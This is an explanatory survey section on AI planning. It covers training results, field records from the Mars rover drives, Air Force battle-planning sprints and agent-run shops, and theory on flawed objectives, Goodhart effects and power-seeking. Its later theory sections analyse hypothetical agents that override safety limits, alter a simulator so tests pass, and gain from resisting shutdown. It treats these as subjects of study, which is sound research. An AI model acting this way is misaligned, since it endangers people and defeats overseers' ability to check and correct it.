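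The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several plans and learns from their scores. A valid plan earned 1 point, a plan that ran but missed the goal earned 0.1, a plan with an impossible action lost 0.1, and an unreadable answer earned 0. The model reached its ceiling of about 80% in half as many passes through the data, but it still solved no problems in the two unseen domains. The scoring rule is slightly odd, since an unreadable answer scores higher than a readable plan with one impossible action.

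This is strong evidence that the small model learned the particular domains instead of a general method, but weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and train on much more varied material. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on obfuscated tasks suggest that it can plan without familiar names, though they don't show which part of its training was responsible.

Training can also reward individual steps. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used a classical planner to score about a million actions in 11 domains:

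| Kind of action | Score | In the delivery task |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | Load the package in London while it is in Paris |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 | None, because every mistake is reversible |
| Has to be undone | 0.5 | Drive to London without the package |
| Possible but wasteful | 0.75 | None at the start |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 | Load the package in Paris |

They used these scores to train models that judge reasoning one step at a time, leaving one domain, about moving through rooms, out of the training data. In that domain, a model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B found the first mistake in 9.5% of faulty plans before training on planning data and in 83.1% afterwards, while still accepting 98.9% of correct plans. Creating the scores required only ordinary processors, whereas other methods often have a language model write and grade many continuations of each step.

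The ability to spot errors therefore transferred to an unseen domain, even though Belcamino and colleagues found that the ability to write plans did not. The experiments used different models and domains, so they don't prove that checking plans is generally easier to learn than writing them. Pisano and Navigli also didn't test whether their judges help a model write more valid plans.

### Dividing the work among agents

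Splitting the Tower of Hanoi into a million separate moves worked because each move depended only on the current position. The days of a trip are harder to separate because they share a budget. In HiMAP-Travel, a system by Bui and colleagues, one agent assigns a city and a suggested budget to each day, and other agents plan the days in parallel. An ordinary program tracks their bookings and rejects any that would exceed the total budget, repeat a venue or mix incompatible forms of transport. If an agent's assignment is impossible, it can return it, and the first agent then revises the whole outline.

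Bui and colleagues compared HiMAP-Travel with DeepTravel, which plans the days in order. Both used the same Qwen3-8B model, training requests and travel tools, and HiMAP-Travel scored nearly nine percentage points higher on the TravelPlanner test. DeepTravel's results varied much more between training runs, from 32.5% to 50.4%, and its best run came close to HiMAP-Travel's average.

On the 180 validation requests, the researchers removed one part of the system at a time.

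| System | Final pass rate |
|---|---|
| HiMAP-Travel | 52.8% |
| Without returning impossible assignments | 48.9% |
| Without planning days in parallel | 45.6% |
| Without the program that tracks bookings | 43.2% |
| Without the coordinating agent | 39.8% |
| DeepTravel | 45.6% |

Without the tracking program, agents that divided the work did slightly worse than one agent planning the days in order. The program seems to have been necessary because the agents couldn't see each other's work, and it gave them an exact record of what was left to spend.

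The full system planned a seven-day trip in 72 seconds instead of 190, but used about 10% more computing time and 15% more tokens. Bui and colleagues trained only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A frontier model might keep track of a budget better by itself, so the improvement in pass rate might not carry over. Planning in parallel should still save time.

### What a verifier leaves unchecked

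HiMAP-Travel's tracking program can stop a trip from going over budget, but it leaves the planning model to make sure that the route is possible and the restaurants suit the request. VAL checks far more, but only what the PDDL files contain. If the files don't record that a road is closed, VAL will approve a plan that uses it.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* proposes that language models also help experts write the descriptions that the verifier relies on, and help users fill in incomplete requests. This saves work, but if a description leaves something out, the planner and the verifier can both miss it. An independent check needs another source, such as a person who knows the task, a separately built simulator, or the real world.

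Even a correct description of the roads and trucks doesn't help if the goal itself is wrong, as with the truck that arrived empty.

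## Records from real use: how often plans fail

There is no trustworthy general figure for how often AI agents' plans fail outside tests. A few organisations have published records of agents planning a rover's route, a battle or a shop's orders, but most lack some of the information needed to calculate a failure rate.

A delivery company that wanted to know how often its agent's plans fail would have to count every plan the agent wrote, including those that staff corrected or threw away, and record whether each package arrived. When a package didn't arrive, somebody would have to decide whether the plan was at fault, since the truck may have broken down or the driver may have taken a wrong turn. A test with a verifier produces this information automatically, but a company that only wants its packages delivered has little reason to collect it.

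### Two drives on Mars

A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so operators can't steer a rover as it moves. They plan each drive in advance as a series of waypoints where the rover takes up new instructions. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed waypoints that Claude had written. It drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

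Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude data and know-how from years of driving rovers. Claude studied images taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised the result and revised it. It then wrote the commands in the rover's markup language. The engineers ran these commands through the simulator they use for the rover every day, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict where the rover would end up and identify hazards.

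The engineers also reviewed the routes themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. One stretch passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Photographs from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided that stretch more precisely. NASA JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and Anthropic admits in it that people had to correct its product.

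The rover completed both drives, but an engineer had to change at least one of the two plans, so whether any plan failed depends on whether such a change counts as failure. The change doesn't necessarily mean the planning was bad, because Claude may have made the best use of the images it had.

Two successes are also weak evidence about the failure rate. A process that failed three times in four would still succeed twice in a row about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one drive in twenty fails, JPL would need 59 successful drives in a row. Even that would measure the whole system, including the simulator, the human drivers and the rover's own software for steering around obstacles between waypoints.

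Neither JPL nor Anthropic compares Claude's routes with a failure rate for human planners, who have been drawing up rover routes for 28 years. The human record includes the Spirit rover, which drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude would halve route-planning time. Both organisations stood to benefit from a success, JPL because it led the demonstration and Anthropic because it sells Claude, though the distance a rover has driven leaves little room for interpretation.

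### Battle plans by software and by staff

The US Air Force has given human and machine planners the same problems in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the 2025 sprints, six companies and a military team built planning tools, and serving personnel used the tools in simulated battles. Nobody carried out the plans, so the results depend on evaluators' judgement.

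In DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, people and software tools wrote "courses of action" for problems such as carrying out an airstrike or protecting a disabled and drifting Navy ship. Evaluators considered 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans, which gives failure rates of 3% and 52%, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force release. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

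In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained why the human planners did so poorly. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, allowed an hour for them and put the participants under stress. Most participants had experience only of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, spacecraft and electronic warfare. The participants also used unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The 52% figure therefore doesn't show how often experienced staff fail at their usual work.

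The software had advantages too. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and under pressure people often forgot or misremembered what was in them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

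The 97% is also the score of the best tool, and choosing the best tool after seeing the results exaggerates how good it is. Suppose seven equally good tools each write 30 plans, and each plan has an 85% chance of being viable. The highest of the seven scores would average about 93%, and the gap above 85% would be due only to luck. Henley gives neither the number of plans nor the other tools' scores, so the size of this effect in DASH-3 is unknown. One participant described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that people still had work to do on them.

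The evaluators weren't independent of the programme, because the squadron that hosts the experiments also analyses the results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. The squadron's commander said the aim was to prove that the process had improved, not that one company's tool was better than another's.

The results were less favorable in the previous sprint, DASH-2, where the companies had two weeks to write software that would choose the best available weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also reports a case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised the share above 90%.

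Major General Robert Claude was more cautious. He told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff needed 16 minutes for three, but that not all of the software's plans would work. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he describes the errors as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his assessment with an enthusiastic press release issued days earlier.

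Subtle errors matter more when a tool produces many plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, staff would have to find and remove 1,800 bad ones, and checking whether a solution uses the wrong sensor takes expertise. A fast planner with the same failure rate as a human team can leave its reviewers with far more bad plans.

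The Air Force has since run larger experiments but hasn't published a comparable figure. In May 2026 it combined several companies' tools in one exercise, with military personnel as the expert evaluators. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), Henley reports one captain as saying that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken before. The developers sat behind the evaluators and changed the software in response to their comments, so a failure rate for the whole fortnight would have mixed several versions of each tool. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. The official account of a later sprint, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, doesn't give a share of viable plans either.

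### A shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat while people restocked the fridge, and the shop lost money.

Anthropic's account of this first phase describes several kinds of failure. For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Both plans were infeasible. When it sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost, every step worked, but the plan didn't achieve its goal of making money. The agent also made a sensible plan to stop issuing discount codes but failed to carry it out, and was issuing them again within days.

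The shop did much better in its second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, when the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. But the agent also had better tools and instructions and could always see what it had paid for its stock, and its customers had grown tired of pressing it for discounts, so the improvement can't be credited to better planning by the model alone.

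One of the most effective changes, in Anthropic's view, was requiring the agent to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them to the customer who asked for it. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

Giving the agent a manager, which was another copy of the same underlying model, worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the two agents had the same blind spots. That fits the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, in which a second model call with no new information didn't make an agent more reliable.

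People also stopped some of the worst plans before they did harm. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States. The plan was infeasible because it broke a hard constraint, but it didn't affect the shop's profits because it was stopped.

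Anthropic mainly reports profit, which can't be converted into a failure rate without a count of the agent's decisions. The company has an interest in showing that its model is improving, although it published many embarrassing details. But many of the customers were Anthropic employees trying to trick the agent, so it probably failed more often than it would have with ordinary shoppers.

### A café and 22 new businesses

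Andon Labs has since given agents more independence. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that used Google's Gemini. Human baristas made the food and drinks. By mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Associated Press reporting cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the spending was on setup.

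Mona had handled much of the set-up well, arranging electricity and internet access, advertising for staff and obtaining a permit for outdoor seating. It was worse at daily ordering. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in the text it could read at one time. If so, these were memory errors rather than planning errors.

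Mona, the agent, placed an infeasible order of 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff pointed this out, the agent suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from Andon Labs' account.

The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the day's revenue. This shows that the business was failing, but not how many of the agent's plans failed, because a well-planned café can also lack customers.

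In a newer experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the total number of attempts is at least clear, because three current models each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000 in real money, a bank account and the ability to take payments, and its agent had to come up with the idea. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives Andon Labs' results.

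| Model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, so the failure rate was 100% if success meant making a profit within 77 hours. That is a harsh standard, because a new business usually has to spend money before it earns any. Andon Labs didn't test businesses run by people under the same rules. The closest comparison is in advertising, where Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%.

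The ranking is also a poor measure of planning ability. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little, even though it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of permit reports for builders and printed funeral programmes, but lost more money because it spent heavily on advertising.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment from earlier in the year, in which seven models each had $300 and 72 hours. None earned anything, so none of the 22 businesses in the two experiments made a profit. The agents lost nearly $3,200 between them, including about $2,800 for running the models, a cost that Andon Labs' figures leave out. Most of the agents chose to sleep for more than half their time, and one slept for more than 40 hours.

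Agents do much better in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,514.70 across five runs. The model, the business and the time allowed all differed from those in the real business, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving from simulation to reality. But it does show that a good score in a simulated shop is weak evidence that an agent can find real customers in three days.

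### Why field records mislead

Selection distorts all of these records, though not always in the same direction. A company that tries an agent on ten kinds of work and keeps it for the two where it does well will record a low failure rate, because its records won't show how the agent did on the other eight.

Human review has a similar effect within a single job. Let $f$ be the share of an agent's plans that would fail, and $r$ the share of those that reviewers catch and discard. If reviewers never reject a good plan, the failure rate among the plans that somebody carries out is

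$$\frac{f(1-r)}{1-fr}.$$

If 10% of an agent's plans are bad and reviewers catch 90% of those, about 1.1% of the plans carried out will fail. If 60% are bad but reviewers catch 99%, about 1.5% will fail. It is therefore hard to tell from outcomes alone whether an agent is usually right, or usually wrong with excellent reviewers. This applies to the Mars drives, because the rover received only routes that had passed a simulator and a team of experts.

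Anecdotes err the other way, making failure look more common than it is. The baristas in Stockholm kept a "Hall of Shame", a shelf that showed customers the strangest things Mona had ordered, including 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, but none of the sensible orders. News coverage is selective in the same way. An AI-written itinerary that sends a tourist to a closed museum might get reported, but one that works isn't news. Such stories can show which mistakes happen, but not how often.

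Usage logs avoid some of this, because software can count every task and every time a user interrupts the agent. But interruptions don't reliably indicate failing plans, since the user may have spotted a mistake, changed their mind or wanted to add a detail. An agent may also run without interruption because its plan is good or because nobody is watching. Interruption rates could therefore rise as users become more attentive, even if the agent's plans stay equally good.

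For these reasons, the existing figures don't give a representative failure rate for AI plans in real use, and they could be too high or too low. They range from no failures in two reviewed drives to 15 failures in 15 businesses, mostly because the tasks, the amount of human help and the definition of success differ. An organisation could still measure the rate for its own work, but it would have to save each plan as the agent first wrote it and have people with no stake in the result judge a random sample.

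## Theory: better planning for a flawed objective

An agent's success depends on how well it achieves its objective and, separately, on how well that objective matches what people want. Most of the failure rates given so far measure how well agents achieve their objectives. When the objective is wrong, it can be better for everyone if the plan fails.

### A plan that is better when it fails

Suppose a delivery company tells an agent to increase the number of packages delivered each day. That number is a proxy objective. Plan B reorders the routes. It scores 7 on the proxy but is truly worth 6, because some drivers dislike the new routes. Plan C removes the limit on drivers' hours from the scheduling software and moves the drivers to longer shifts. It scores 12 but is truly worth −20, because tired drivers crash. Doing nothing scores 0 on both measures.

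C takes more steps than B, so a short-sighted planner finds B and stops there. A better planner finds C and attempts it. If C works with probability $q$ and otherwise changes nothing, the expected true value is $-20q$. Raising $q$ from 50% to 95% lowers the expected true value from −10 to −19. If the proxy were right and C were worth 12, the same improvement would raise the expected value from 6 to 11.4.

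An agent that knows its own limits would attempt C only when $12q > 7$, which means when $q$ is above about 58%.

| Chance that C works | Plan the agent picks | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | B | 7 | 6 |
| 50% | B | 7 | 6 |
| 60% | C | 7.2 | −12 |
| 75% | C | 9 | −15 |
| 95% | C | 11.4 | −19 |

The proxy score never falls as the agent improves. The true value stays at 6 and then drops suddenly, so tests on an agent with a 50% chance of carrying out C would reveal no problem.

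In the example, the plan with the highest proxy score is harmful by assumption. If C were truly worth 10, better planning would help even though the proxy was inaccurate. Several formal results address when a high proxy score does not correspond to high true value.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

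Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, good engagement, diverse content and the community's well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. The best possible state has 5 of each, a total of 20. A system that optimises the proxy might pass through that state, so it would raise the total at first. But the proxy is highest when the site has about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, which is a total of only 14.1.

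The general result holds because the robot can lower any attribute the proxy omits, as long as that attribute is above its minimum, and use the freed resources for something the proxy counts. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. The harm depends on how low those minimums are.

The main theorem covers every objective that omits at least one attribute. For any level of true value, however low, optimising the proxy eventually takes the true value below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical conditions, guarantee this.

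The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that the robot optimises it fully. An agent that stops early might leave people better off. The theorem gives no figure for how good a planner must be before it does harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute the proxy doesn't mention exactly as it was, so that gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. This is hard to arrange because nobody has a list of everything the proxy leaves out. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantees improvement up to a point, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between updates. Better planning makes it harder to limit change between updates, since an agent that does a month's work overnight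 leaves people little time to notice what is going wrong.

### Objectives that contain errors

An objective can also include everything that matters and still score some plans wrongly. The simplest case is best-of-$n$ selection, in which an agent writes $n$ candidate plans, scores each one, and carries out the highest-scoring one. A plan's score is its true value plus an error. A larger $n$ means a more thorough search.

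The result depends on how common huge errors are. Suppose one plan in a thousand has a hugely inflated score, by an amount that varies greatly and is unrelated to the plan's quality. Among ten candidates, the chance of including such a plan is only 1%, so the winner is usually a good plan. Among 5,000 candidates, the chance is over 99%, and the winner is usually the plan with the most inflated score. That plan's true quality is average, so the longer search does no better than picking a plan at random.

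*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result of this type. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper considers a plan chosen at random from those that score above a threshold, which is close to best-of-$n$ but not identical. If the errors are heavy-tailed (extreme values are not especially rare) and true value has much lighter tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to the average over all plans. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the expected true value without limit.

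In both cases the proof assumes that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is probably false in practice. Under that assumption, the worst outcome is an average plan. Plan C is far worse than average. It scores well because it harms the drivers, so its error is not independent of its true value.

Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a network that predicts human approval. As a safeguard, they penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues also find that this penalty may not help if the scores are heavy-tailed. The language model could give its usual answers nearly all the time and, very rarely, an answer with an enormous score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high without its behaviour changing much or its answers getting any better.

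*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-$n$ avoids this severe form of the problem for a broad class of scores, including some heavy-tailed ones but not the most extreme. For these scores, the winner's average score can grow no faster than a power of $\log n$. This limits the proxy score but doesn't guarantee that the winner is truly good.

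Whether real errors are heavy-tailed is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested one small and one medium-sized reward model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They measured scores rather than errors, and the models are old, so the results are only mildly reassuring about current systems.

### Knowing when to stop

If optimisation helps at first and harms later, a developer could try to stop in between. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. It treats the proxy and the true objective as two directions in a space of possible behaviours, separated by some angle. Early in training, the agent can move almost straight in the proxy's direction, which also improves performance on the true objective. Later it reaches the limits of what is possible and has to move along them. If the two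 directions are at most $\theta$ degrees apart, a step is certain to help as long as it is within $90 - \theta$ degrees of the proxy's direction. The rule is to stop when no such step remains.

The rule is cautious and may stop while further steps would still help. It also requires an upper limit on $\theta$, and a developer who knew how far the proxy was from the true objective would already know a lot about that objective.

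Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI can't know what effect strong optimisation of a proxy will have. Drawing on recent mathematical work, they distinguish three outcomes: optimisation remains useful, becomes useless, or becomes harmful because higher proxy scores go with lower true value. The outcome depends largely on whether the proxy's errors have heavier tails than the true value, which nobody can calculate without a mathematical description of what people want. They conclude that developers need to set a limit on optimisation in advance, with a safety margin.

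The mathematical work covers only particular families of distributions, so the view that harm is the plausible default for general-purpose systems is an unproven judgement. Developers can also optimise a little at a time, have people judge the results, and stop when the judgements get worse. But this works only if people can recognise the harm and reverse it. In the delivery example, it would have missed the sudden drop until the agent had already attempted C.

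### How much an objective would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer must put into an objective to make it safe for a very capable agent. They study objectives that score only the outcome, not how the agent achieved it. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

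#### The set-up

A designer has true preferences $r^*$, which give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer writes a proxy $\hat r$ before the agent has learned how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent with an uninformed policy knows nothing about the environment or what people want. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The best average value such a policy can achieve is $V_0$.

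An agent with an uninformed objective is much more dangerous, because it models the environment perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best average value from optimising such an objective is $\bar V$, which is expected to be far below $V_0$. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V$ and $V_0$.

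One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent making random edits would struggle to get any of them accepted.

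#### The main theorem

To keep average performance at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true preferences:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, and $p$ is the highest of these averages. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the value obtained with the uninformed objective.

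The factor $1/p$ is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a list of safe outcomes needs about a million entries to be likely to include an attainable one. An objective with a shorter list leaves the agent to pick from outcomes the designer never considered.

As an illustration with invented numbers, if the threshold is 0.5 and the second term in the brackets is 0.001, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the objective must then contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is much less than the text used to train a large language model, though only part of that text provides information about what people value. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent. Nobody has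 measured the quantities in the formula, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that a safe objective is infeasible.

It also assumes, unrealistically, that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with equal value, and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances.

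That argument seems weak for broad groups. "The grid keeps running with its safety limits unchanged" covers a huge number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always achieve one of them. For such a group, $p$ is close to 1 and the lower limit is only a few bits. The case for an enormous requirement therefore depends on human preferences being too complex for broad groups to capture. Marklund and colleagues reply in part that a designer can patch any particular failure, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

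#### Limited capability

Their other main result is more hopeful, and they call it Goldilocks' law. They consider an agent that maximises

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected proxy score}) - (\text{departure from default behaviour}),$$

where the default is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation. They prove that however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit and some value of $\lambda$ above zero give better results than $V_0$. The only further condition of substance is that the default policies sometimes differ in true value.

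The proof uses a proxy that adds random noise to a heavily scaled-down version of the true preferences. Optimizing weakly for this proxy makes good policies slightly more likely, and the effects of the noise cancel out on average. If the optimization were strong, it would mostly select for noise.

The delivery example has the same pattern. An agent that can't plan is worth 0, one that finds only B is worth 6, and one that reliably carries out C is worth almost −20. The theorem proves only that a suitable pairing of proxy and strength exists. It doesn't show that a developer's actual proxy is suitable, how to find the right strength, or whether the gain would be large enough to notice. Even a brilliant agent would have "limited capability" in the theorem's narrow sense if it stayed close to default behaviour.

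#### Another definition of catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same researchers, defines catastrophe differently. It replaces $V_0$ with baseline value, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The other end of the scale is orthogonal value, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In Minecraft, a video game where players build cities out of blocks, an example might be a world of randomly scattered blocks.

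Performance is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if it falls at least a share $\eta$ of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value. This distinguishes a disaster from a small mistake, such as a robot knocking over a vase. If the orthogonal value for the delivery company were −1,000, plan C would be catastrophic only to degree 0.02. The standard case is also not a malicious agent. A scrambled Minecraft world, for example, contains no city, but it is very unlikely to contain the city the player would hate most.

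### Would a better planner resist being switched off?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, are useful for many goals. For example, an agent can't finish a plan if someone switches it off. If the idea is right, better planners might take these steps whatever their objective.

Turner and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about power-seeking in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In their setup, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an optimal policy. Power means the average value the agent could achieve from a given state across many possible reward functions. Thorstad (2026) explains the theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and criticises the conclusions people draw from them.

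Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and then choose between two other permanent states. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Shutting down has the highest reward in two of them, so a patient agent stays on in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutting down, it would stay on in 99% of assignments. The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions. If the first region offers all the options of the second, after relabelling the states, and perhaps more, then at least as many assignments of reward favour going to the first region as to the second.

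Thorstad objects to the step from this theorem to a prediction about AI. His "Dreamland" example replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The number of states seems a poor guide to what agents will do, because a modeller can change it by describing the same situation in more detail. If it were a good guide, developers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland.

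He also objects that training doesn't assign rewards at random. A person who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of possible criminal preferences, but it doesn't make the person more likely to be a criminal. Likewise, the share of conceivable objectives that favour avoiding shutdown isn't the probability that a trained system will have such an objective.

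These objections succeed against the counting argument, but a particular flawed objective can still create an incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose there is a chance $s$ that somebody will switch off the delivery agent before C is complete. Its expected score is then $12q(1-s)$, so preventing the shutdown would raise that score by $12qs$. This gain grows as the agent gets better at carrying out C. The calculation assumes that this agent maximises this score and that resisting does not itself lower the score, but it assumes nothing about most objectives.

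Thorstad would dispute the last assumption. He writes that he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument that AI will disempower humanity requires agents that want power and care so little about everything else that they would do anything to get it. He thinks that neither the theorems nor informal arguments establish that AI agents will be like this.

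As evidence that language models have competing values, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the problem, but an answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how an agent will act. GPT-4o often broke its constraints under pressure when it acted as an agent in Jiang and Tang's tests.

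### Do the theorems apply to real agents?

Most of these results describe perfect optimisation or its limit, while the agents in use make many mistakes, which is a good reason not to treat the theorems as forecasts. But the delivery agent could do harm without being an optimal planner, as long as it found C and had a better than 58% chance of carrying it out.

Training an agent on a reward also doesn't necessarily make that reward its goal. Maier and colleagues divide the gap between the reward and the learned goal into three errors. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data may be unrepresentative, and the training process may not find the best network available. A system trained to recognise insects in photographs may have learned to detect leaves instead, and fail when an insect is on something else. Similarly, an agent trained to maximise deliveries might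 not have deliveries as a goal.

This weakens any argument that starts from "the agent will maximise its reward". It doesn't make the agent safe, because the same errors could spoil a perfectly written objective. Training also favours networks that score well, whatever their goals, so errors in the score still affect which network it produces.

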